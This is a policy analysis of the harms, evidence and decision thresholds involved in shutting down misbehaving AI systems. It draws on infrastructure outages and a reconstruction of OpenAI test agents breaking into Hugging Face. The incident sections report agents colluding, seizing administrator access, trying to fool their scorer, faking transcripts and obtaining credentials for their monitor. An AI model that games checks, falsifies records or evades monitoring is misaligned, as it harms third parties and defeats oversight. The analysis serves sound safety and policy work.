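On July 8, 2022, engineers upgrading the network of the Canadian telecom company Rogers removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached its central equipment. The excess overloaded that equipment, and more than 12 million customers lost service for about a day. Canada's telecom regulator hired a consultancy, Xona Partners, to investigate. Xona found that Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services over the same core network, which engineers also used to manage the equipment remotely. When the core failed, the engineers lost remote access to the equipment they needed to repair, and many of their own phones stopped working.

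Officials who disconnect a network to contain an AI could make the same mistake by cutting the link that engineers need to confirm that the AI has stopped, or to turn everything else back on.

When the Canadian carrier Rogers had a nationwide outage in July 2022, many of its customers couldn't call 911. Its towers were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to a competitor's working network. Payments also failed across the country because Interac, which handles debit cards and transfers between Canadian banks, depended on Rogers. Even people who used another phone company and whose bank was working could be unable to pay by debit card. That September, the main Canadian carriers agreed to carry each other's emergency calls in a major outage.

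People died in a similar outage in Australia three years later. Just after midnight on September 18, 2025, the carrier Optus upgraded a firewall, and many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, stopped connecting in parts of four states and territories. According to the independent review, engineers had followed a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls (RNZ, 2025). James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over almost 14 hours, and that the review found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia.

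The government found out late. James Chisholm, a senior official in Australia's communications department, told senators that Optus first notified the department at 2:45 that afternoon (Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). Seven minutes later the company said that the problem was over and put the number of calls involved at no more than ten. Chisholm linked the failure to three deaths, the review linked it to two, and Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports an initial count of four. It takes months to establish whether a failed call caused a death, so an official deciding whether to end a shutdown would not have a reliable count of deaths.

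A phone is supposed to switch to another carrier when its own can't connect an emergency call. In the Optus outage this often didn't happen, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, describes the failure as a deeper, unresolved problem. A partly working carrier can therefore be more dangerous to callers than one that is off. If officials have to suspend a mobile carrier, they should make sure that its towers also stop transmitting or that other carriers have agreed to take its emergency calls.

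Medical payments are similarly vulnerable. In February 2024 ransomware disabled Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for a large part of the US health system. In an American Hospital Association survey the next month, 94% of responding hospitals reported financial damage and 74% reported effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. The hospitals were reporting to their own lobbying group, but effects on patient care are plausible because pharmacies couldn't check what a patient's insurance would cover.

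### A cloud region

On the night of October 19, 2025, an outage began in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Northern Virginia region, a group of data centers where customers rent computers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the trouble started at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, when a fault in an automated system left programs unable to find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS had fixed that by 2:40 a.m. But while the database was unreachable, the system that assigns physical servers to customers had lost track of many servers, and it became overloaded trying to catch up. Customers had trouble starting new machines, and connection errors continued until the afternoon. The last problems ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the start.

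Machines that were already running mostly kept running, whereas an ordered shutdown would stop those as well and leave the company to restart everything at once. CrowdStrike's mistake lasted 78 minutes, but repairs took days. An estimate of the harm from a six-hour stop should therefore include recovery time, which could easily be longer than the stop.

The outage affected people far from Virginia. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists the messaging app Signal, Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites and apps as disrupted. Several British banks and the UK tax authority's website also had problems, partly because AWS runs some of its worldwide functions from the Virginia region. The AI search company Perplexity went down too, although nothing was wrong with its models.

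Estimates of the losses come from companies that serve the insurance industry. CyberCube estimated insured losses from the AWS outage at $38 million to $581 million, which covers only part of the damage because many policies pay nothing for the first several hours. Parametrix estimated the CrowdStrike failure's direct cost to the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is within the range of $1.6 billion to $12.5 billion that older methods give for a day without internet across the entire United States. It seems likely both that the low end of that range is too low and that a crashed computer costs much more than a lost connection.

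### Power grids

A grid has to match generation to demand from second to second. If a very large customer suddenly stops drawing electricity, power plants briefly produce too much, their turbines speed up, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Grid operators install capacitor banks to hold voltage up on busy lines, and when the load drops, those banks push it too high. Excessive voltage or frequency can damage equipment and trigger protection systems that disconnect other machines.

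Large numbers of data centers in Northern Virginia have suddenly disconnected from the grid three times, and nobody ordered any of these events. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes the first in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed, and the line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it. Each attempt made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second. But equipment at many data centers switches them to backup power after about three dips in a minute, and they stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, most of it at the third dip, and didn't return for hours. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage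 at 7% above normal, so operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage.

The second event came in February 2025. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts its size at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The third was the largest PJM has seen. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts it at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of all the power PJM was delivering then. A cable had pulled loose from a fitting on a transmission line in the territory of Dominion, the local utility. The protective equipment worked as designed, but data centers with a combined demand of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power anyway. That raised the voltage, which about a minute later caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM brought the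 system back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within half an hour.

These events did bystanders no serious harm. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, and the frequency peaked at only 60.092 hertz. Under North American rules, generators are expected to stay connected below 60.5 hertz. If frequency rises roughly in proportion to the lost load, reaching that level would take a sudden loss of about 20,000 megawatts. The two main groups of data centers in Northern Virginia have a combined maximum demand of about 6,400 megawatts, according to Dominion's figures, so switching them all off at once probably wouldn't threaten the frequency of the eastern grid.

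Local voltage is the bigger worry, because the second wave in July shows how one disconnection can cause another. An abrupt order covering half the data centers in a county might also disconnect the other half, along with any factory or hospital whose equipment is equally sensitive. Those sites would then run on their own generators, which is tolerable for a few hours if the generators start.

A staged shutdown would avoid most of this. NERC recommends that grid operators limit how fast large customers connect and reconnect, and the same reasoning applies to disconnecting. If the grid operator knew the schedule, it could turn power plants down and switch off capacitor banks as each block of demand disconnected. Shutting down five blocks of about 1,300 megawatts, ten minutes apart, would take Northern Virginia's two main data center groups offline in 40 minutes, and each block would be smaller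 than the 2024 event.

An escaping AI system may be able to copy itself in 40 minutes. To avoid this, officials could have operators cut the data centers' outside network connections first and reduce the power afterward. Electricity demand would still drop suddenly, because computers use less power when they have no requests to answer, but probably by much less than if the power were cut all at once. In either case, someone would have to call the grid operator before anyone opens a breaker. The call takes a minute, but an official who has never dealt with electricity could easily forget it.

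Accidental losses of data-center load are becoming more common. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025, and that the number in Texas has climbed since 2023. On July 16, 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centers by the end of the year. Rules on how much disturbance a data center must tolerate before it disconnects should follow in 2027. According to Wharton, NERC's draft would also require the owners and operators of sites of 50 megawatts or more to register if the sites connect to high-voltage lines. The register is for grid planning, but officials could also use it to find out which company to call about a large site in an emergency.

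### Training clusters, model-serving sites and cloud regions

The harm to bystanders from shutting down a data center depends mostly on what it is used for.

A training cluster is a large group of chips that a developer uses to build a model. If it is stopped, the developer loses the work done since the program last saved its progress, usually hours at most, plus the time the cluster is down. Almost nobody outside the company would notice on the first day. If the suspicious system is still in training, officials can reasonably act on fairly weak evidence, provided they reduce the power gradually. They should first check that the same building isn't also serving customers, because companies move chips between the two uses.

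Closing a site that runs a finished model for customers affects everyone who uses that model, although not all at once. The developer can usually send requests to its other sites, which then run more slowly or reject some requests. In June 2025 a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and some requests to ChatGPT failed for much of a day. To stop a model completely, officials would have to close every site that runs it, so it would be easier to order the developer to withdraw it.

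The harm from withdrawing a model depends on what its customers rely on it for, and there is less evidence about this than about ordinary computer failures. In a federal survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, for example to flag patients who might be getting worse. Much of this software is small and runs inside the records system, so losing a frontier model wouldn't affect it, but losing the cloud region that hosts the records would. Chatbots that draft notes or answer clinicians' questions are more vulnerable to a model shutdown because they usually send each request to a developer's servers.

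The withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 is the clearest case of customers losing a frontier model overnight. Most could switch to Anthropic's older models, and nobody seems to have linked a death or a major business failure to the withdrawal. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would probably do more harm.

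Long use of AI may also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics introduced the AI. The study was observational, so other changes, such as in the mix of patients, may have contributed to the drop. If AI use did weaken the doctors' skills, they would be a less reliable backup in a shutdown.

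A general cloud region is the worst of these places to close, because most of its customers have nothing to do with AI. Closing it would disrupt banks, shops and hospital suppliers within minutes, as the AWS outage did. Some would have a copy of their systems running in another region, but that only helps if the copy doesn't depend on the first region for logins or databases. The shared data center in the Brown scenario poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Its other tenants might include a payroll company or a clinic's records supplier, and officials probably wouldn't know until they asked the operator.

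The table assumes that officials give no advance warning.

| Measure | Who is harmed | How soon | Backup that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training cluster | The developer | Hours of lost work, then delay | Saved copies of the model in progress |
| Close one model-serving site | The model's users, through slow or failed requests | Minutes | Spare capacity at other sites |
| Withdraw a model everywhere | Firms and clinicians whose tools call it | Minutes | An older or rival model that the customer has already tested |
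| Disconnect a shared data center | Tenants with no link to the AI | Minutes | The tenants' own copies in another building |
| Close a cloud region | Banks, shops, hospitals and app users, many of them far away | Minutes, with problems continuing for hours after the restart | A second region that can run without the first; paper records |
| Suspend a phone carrier | Emergency callers and people paying by card | Immediately | Emergency calls over other networks; cash |
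| Cut power to many data centers at once | Their users, and possibly nearby electricity customers | Seconds for the grid, longer for users if backup power starts | Reducing demand in steps agreed with the grid operator |
| Cut off a region's internet | Patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or injuries first, then people who need regular treatment | Minutes to hours for the first group, days for the second | Working phone lines, and hospitals outside the region with room for more patients |

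## What can be known in time

Before choosing any of these measures, an official needs to establish whether the incident is real, whether an AI system is causing it, whether the system's operator has lost control, where the system is running, and whether the measure would reach it. Different people hold the evidence on each question. When the hospital in the Brown scenario calls, it can show that an intruder is in its network but not that the intruder is an AI acting alone, because a criminal using an AI tool leaves much the same traces. Only the firm knows what instructions it gave the agent. The data-center operator knows which machines the firm rents but not what they are doing.

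The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of people trying to piece such evidence together. It took them nine days, although the victim and the operator both wanted the answer and worked together once they made contact.

### What people knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI describes warnings that came two weeks before the attack. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through a shared software store, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level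 control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The managers responsible for incident response had not realized that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Nothing suggests that any official knew about this. If OpenAI had told an official on July 5, she could reasonably have asked the company to keep the tests off until it understood what the agents had done. She would have known that an AI was responsible, who ran it, and where. Nobody outside OpenAI would learn this for another two weeks. But she would have had no evidence yet that anyone else was in danger.

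The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 4:38 a.m. UTC on Saturday, July 11. Within 13 hours of running their first command there, they had administrative access to several groups of the company's machines. Accounts differ on when Hugging Face noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday, July 16, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

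That weekend an official could have established that the incident was real, and justified helping Hugging Face disconnect its own systems and warning similar companies. She could not have justified an order against the source, because the traffic led to people who were not responsible for the attack. The agents were working through a stranger's account on a storage service, another stranger's rented cloud computer and some public websites, and they sent commands to the captured machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. Cutting off any of these might have interrupted the attack for a while, but it would also have disrupted an uninvolved person or company.

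The official would also have struggled to tell whether her order had worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the start of July 12, but could not establish why. The attack then dropped off, and Hugging Face cut the remaining access on July 13. If the official had ordered a disconnection late on July 11, she would have seen the attack fade within hours and might well have credited her order.

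By July 16 Hugging Face had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know which model was involved. It thought the attacker might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this account "the victim's view".

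An official reading the July 16 statement could have justified asking developers and cloud companies to preserve their records and search them for the accounts and credentials that Hugging Face had identified, but she would not have known whom to order to stop. She might also have wrongly concluded that the emergency was over, since the intruder had been gone for three days. OpenAI was still running the test, and on July 19 agents broke into more of the company's own systems.

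Hugging Face's analysis nearly stalled because the safeguards on the commercial AI models it tried first couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and blocked real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A government that withdrew every leading model in an emergency would also leave its investigators without AI for this work, unless they already had their own model ready, as Hugging Face now recommends.

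On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 p.m. UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of access privileges in the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 5:37 p.m., but they saw no connection to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on the outside account, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized the two incidents were one. That day's news coverage, such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*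 (2026), still blamed an unidentified AI agent framework.

From July 20 an official could have justified ordering OpenAI to stop the models involved and preserve its records. OpenAI was already stopping them, so the order would have been useful mainly for checking that the company had found them all. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used that family of research models. On July 29 it found and shut down another version, which had little traffic, so an official who had accepted the July 23 assurance would have been wrong for six days.

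Another model could also continue an attack that the stopped models had begun. During the July 19 break-in, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code left by the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. An order to stop only the models that attacked Hugging Face would not have covered this model.

### How the account changed

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to "the agent" in the singular and describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, after the agent inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later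 corrected the attack's reported length, and on July 30 it corrected its account of the third parties involved. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test, and someone still unidentified had set up the outside system that the agents used. An official who had relied on the first version might have acted against the wrong people.

The August 26 report by Wijk and colleagues describes a much larger event. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal the answers. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions.

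For a stop order, the number of agents matters more than their motive. Someone who thought only one agent was responsible on July 21 might have ordered OpenAI to end a single run, which would have left hundreds of agents running if OpenAI had not already stopped them. The motive matters more in deciding on a restart. If the agents were only trying to get answers, ending the test removes the reason for the attack. If they were working out how to deceive whatever was checking them, someone needs to examine the checks before the model runs again.

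### Evidence that only the developer has

Wijk and colleagues could correct the story because OpenAI gave them access. They spent six days at the company over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and the seventh was added at OpenAI's request. The investigators couldn't run the research model that had led the attack. They say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

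These seem like reasonable terms for a voluntary study, but such a study is unlikely to produce quick answers. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they call those agents "often-unreliable". They learned only on their third visit, in mid-August, that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage in a joint project. An official with a day to decide would have to rely on information less reliable than the investigators' first draft.

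According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to have much more access in future. They would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior, which would help explain why a system misbehaved. For an emergency order, it would be enough to know which copies are running, on which machines and with which credentials, and a developer could keep that list ready. OpenAI's experience with the version it found on July 29 suggests that even this list is hard to keep complete.

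### Records that the system can alter

In the Brown scenario, the agent gives the firm falsified logs. Something similar happened on a small scale in OpenAI's tests. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden program had run something else. The fakes they found were obvious tests, and setting one up left visible traces, but they could not rule out better fakes that they had missed.

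OpenAI also reports that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. Both reports found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, with little or no sign that they wanted to deceive people. This offers an official little reassurance, since a record altered to fool a scorer would also mislead her. On July 19, less than three hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert, agents obtained credentials for the tool.

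Records kept by someone else are harder to fake. The match on July 20 was convincing because the same credentials and outside account appeared in the records of two companies investigating separately. To hide the connection, the agents would have had to alter both companies' records consistently.

The official in the Brown scenario could try the same thing on the first night by asking the data-center operator for its traffic records. If the operator recorded a connection to the hospital that is missing from the firm's logs, the logs are wrong. This check might take an hour, compared with days for a forensic examination. It would fail if the agent sent its traffic through other computers, as OpenAI's agents did. A match would show only that the firm's machines had contacted the hospital, and a thief with a stolen password could have been using them.

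The law can also hold missing evidence against the party that controlled it. American courts can tell a jury to assume that records a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case. OpenAI's current 30-minute rule for flagged activity works in a similar way. Under that rule, the responders who established on June 27 that the alert was real would have paused the run two weeks before the attack. A statute could let an official isolate a firm's machines if the firm can't produce trustworthy records by a deadline.

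### A simulated National Security Council

When nobody knows who is responsible, officials may also disagree about what kind of emergency they face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, to see how people would respond. Between 11 and 14 participants played the National Security Council's senior members, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and had two hours to advise the President.

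In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and no one knows who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate or reveal any motive.

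The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to move against China, including around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and seek its cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn might have prevented the best response in the second.

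The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These were strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data center disrupts its other tenants, but officials can reverse it, and it doesn't commit the government to a conclusion about who is responsible.

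Players in all four runs doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines. They asked which systems they could turn off selectively, what the economic effects would be, and which infrastructure to unplug first. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they favored more aggressive and disruptive action. That is understandable with 26 people dead, but it means officials can end up favoring the measures that need the strongest evidence when their evidence is weak.

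The exercise is better evidence of how opinions divide than of what a real council would do. RAND counted only 17 current or former government officials among the 50 players, and the rest were analysts. The organizers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Most importantly, the players didn't have to work out who was responsible, because the organizers told them after a week. In July 2026, finding out who was responsible took longer than a week, even though the operator cooperated and recognized its own agents.

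### What Perez's incident study can show

Perez's study of AI incidents is the closest thing to a count of how often people stop a harmful system. Its main finding is that nobody did so in roughly 80% of 1,213 cases, but that figure depends on how he classified them. He fixed the rules before classifying began, so he could not adjust the categories to suit the results, and two language models classified the incidents independently.

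The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit well with either of Perez's explanations for a failure to stop an AI system, which are a lack of legal authority and a lack of technical capacity. OpenAI had the right to stop its own tests, and it did so within six hours of the July 19 alert. It had the same right and much the same ability on June 27, but its staff misjudged what they were seeing. If many of Perez's cases were like this, better laws and shutdown tools would prevent fewer of them than his figures suggest.

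Two language models trained on much of the same text may make the same coding mistakes, so their agreement shows that the rules produce consistent answers, but not that the answers are right. It is also hard to judge from a news report whether someone could have stopped a system. Perez treats the Hugging Face attack as one that the victim stopped. That is only partly true, because many of the agents had already quit, which Wijk and colleagues took weeks to find out.

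The wording of a rule can greatly change what AI classifiers detect. Using classifiers with a narrow definition, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. The search that found 96 faked transcripts missed some that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board.

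A check by human readers would settle much of this. If people recoded a random sample of 200 of Perez's incidents and also found no stop in 80% of them, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. An error of that size would not change his broad conclusion. The split between missing authority and missing technology could change more easily, because it depends on a harder judgment about what someone could have done.

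### How strong the evidence must be

The Kill Switch Act requires a determination that a covered incident has occurred, and the FRONTIER Act requires a foreseeable and material risk. Neither phrase specifies how strong the evidence must be. American and British law already contain several standards that Congress could use.

"Reasonable grounds", the test for suspending a network under Britain's Communications Act, is the easiest of these standards to meet. The official needs facts that would lead a sensible person to share her belief, but she doesn't have to gather them herself. In *O'Hara v. Chief Constable of the RUC* (1996), which concerned an arrest on reasonable suspicion, the House of Lords held that a police officer could rely on a colleague's briefing, but that an order from a superior was not enough by itself. By the same reasoning, an official could act on Hugging Face's account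 without inspecting its servers, but not just because a minister told her to.

"Substantial evidence" is a test American courts use to check an agency's findings. It requires enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if that evidence doesn't show the conclusion is more likely than not. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951) that courts must also consider the evidence against the finding. An official who relied on the hospital's complaint and never mentioned the firm's clean logs could lose for that reason, even if the logs turned out to be false. When a statute doesn't set a test, the federal appeals court in Washington, which would hear challenges under the Kill Switch Act, generally requires about the same factual support.

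"Clear and convincing evidence" is evidence that a claim is highly probable. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required at least this standard before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, because a mistake would harm that person much more than the state. A developer could make a similar argument about a shutdown, but it would be weaker because the developer would lose money rather than liberty.

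The table applies the three standards to what the two companies' investigators knew in July. The judgments are rough, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Standard | July 16: an AI agent carried out the attack | July 20: the agents were OpenAI's | July 20: OpenAI had lost the ability to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, because the agents got back online two days after OpenAI rebuilt the software store |
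| Substantial evidence | Probably | Yes | Doubtful, because OpenAI had halted the test runs within hours |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Probably not, with the model and its operator unknown | Probably, given the matching records | No |

An official who had to prove a loss of control would therefore have had trouble doing so even after attribution was nearly certain. This is a reason to base the trigger on what the system has done, such as breaking into other people's computers. How much control the operator still has would then affect only who receives the order.

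Congress could also require stronger evidence for broader measures, as it has done with food. The Food and Drug Administration can detain a suspect shipment for up to 30 days if it has "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded. To order a recall, it needs a "reasonable probability" that the food is adulterated or carries undeclared allergens and will cause serious harm or death, and it must first let the company recall the food voluntarily. Detention required credible evidence of a serious threat to health until Congress lowered the standard in 2011.

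A similar law for AI might let an official disconnect identified machines for three days on reasonable grounds, and require substantial evidence to keep them off longer or to shut down a whole data center. The hospital's call and one mismatch in the traffic records might be enough for the first order. Investigators could then use the three days to copy the disks, which could provide the evidence for a longer order. The comparison with food fails if the system can copy itself, because a detained shipment stays where it is. An official who disconnected the firm's machines might find that the agent had already moved, and she would then need new evidence about a location she hadn't yet identified.

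## How sure a decision-maker should be

Standards such as "substantial evidence" govern how well an official must support a finding, but not how likely an emergency has to be before a shutdown is worthwhile. An official might have excellent evidence that the chance of disaster is 5%. Whether 5% is enough depends on how much harm the shutdown and the disaster would each do, and how much of the disaster's harm the shutdown would prevent.

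### The threshold probability

Suppose a stop costs C whether or not the emergency is real. A real emergency would cost L if nobody intervened, and the stop would prevent a share of that loss, e, which normally lies between 0 and 1. Call the probability that the emergency is real p. If officials do nothing, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. If they order the stop, they pay C and still suffer whatever it fails to prevent, so the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Stopping is better when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

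p > C ÷ (e × L)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability.

The same reasoning applies to many decisions under uncertainty. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal order of offers. Its threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + β), where β is the harm of wrongly moving a kidney out of order divided by the harm of wrongly keeping it there. For a shutdown, a false alarm costs C, and a missed emergency costs eL − C, the preventable loss minus the cost of the shutdown. Setting β to the second cost divided by the first gives C ÷ (eL) again.

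All the dollar figures and values of e in this table are illustrative.

| Measure | C | L | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad stop | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| One site taken offline | $20 million | $1 trillion | 0.3 | Under 0.01% |
| Broad stop that prevents very little | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.005 | 200% |
| Broad stop, smaller emergency | $10 billion | $5 billion | 0.3 | 667% |
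| One site, smaller emergency | $20 million | $5 billion | 0.3 | 1.3% |

The $10 billion cost is within the range of older estimates for a day without internet across the United States, and $1 trillion is about twelve days of American output. In the first row, a 1-in-30 chance of a real emergency is enough to justify the stop. Taking one site offline requires a chance of only about 1 in 15,000. In the third row, the stop would cost $10 billion and prevent $5 billion of damage, so the threshold is above 100% and even certainty of an emergency would not justify the order.

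The last two rows use a loss of $5 billion, which is closer to recent warnings. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said a network of AI agents linked by malware could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI gets stronger. At $5 billion, a broad stop is never worthwhile, but closing one site is if the chance of a real emergency is above 1.3%. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the paper that the Hugging Face break-in was negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue. If he is right, this smaller loss is the better guide to incidents of that kind, and officials should mostly be thinking about single sites.

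Some statutes would not let an official act on this calculation. The FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" could arguably include a 3.3% chance of catastrophe, but the Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident.

### What an alarm is worth

A low threshold for ordering a shutdown may be reasonable, because a real emergency can be improbable even after a good alarm. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the incidents officials review is a real loss of control, and a monitoring system catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 incidents, 100 are real and cause 90 alarms. The other 99,900 cause 999 alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real.

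That is still above the 3.3% threshold, so one alarm would justify the $10 billion stop even though such alarms are wrong eleven times out of twelve. An official would find the decision very hard to defend in public afterward, but it would be right if the inputs were right.

The starting probability is the least certain input. The same alarm would mean a 48% chance of an emergency if 1 incident in 100 were real, but a 0.9% chance if 1 in 10,000 were, which is too low to justify the broad stop. Nobody has seen enough of these incidents to know which figure is closest.

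A second alarm of the same quality would go off for 81 of the 90 real incidents and about ten of the 999 harmless ones. If it does go off, the probability that the incident is real rises to about 89%. Officials should therefore consider waiting for a second check, an option missing from the formula, which compares only stopping now with never stopping.

With the table's first-row figures, stopping on the first alarm would save about $14.8 billion on average after subtracting the cost of the stop. Waiting for a second alarm before stopping would save about $21.5 billion, because officials would rarely pay for a needless stop. Waiting is better as long as e stays above about 0.21 in the meantime.

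The 89% is correct only if the two alarms make their mistakes independently. When American crews received a false warning of a Soviet attack in 1979, they could check it against separate radars and satellites. Two AI monitors that read the same logs are not separate in this way. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the probability that two alarms were right would be only 14%.

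An adversarial system makes this worse because it can influence what the monitors see. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that advanced models might evade standard monitoring, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool monitoring them. If a monitor catches 90% of real cases, the absence of an alert lowers the probability of an emergency from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If the system has learned to hide and the monitor catches only 10%, the absence of an alert lowers it only to about 1 in 1,100. An official who doesn't know the monitor has been fooled would wrongly take the absence of an alert as good news. In the Brown scenario, the firm makes this mistake with its clean logs.

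Clean test results have a similar weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one and initially gives even odds that the model is unsafe. By its calculation, she needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would do harm once in 100 tests, and 92,097 if it would do harm once in 10,000. Nobody could run that many careful tests on the first night of an emergency. A model that could tell when it was being tested might also pass them all despite being unsafe.

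### What a stop can still prevent

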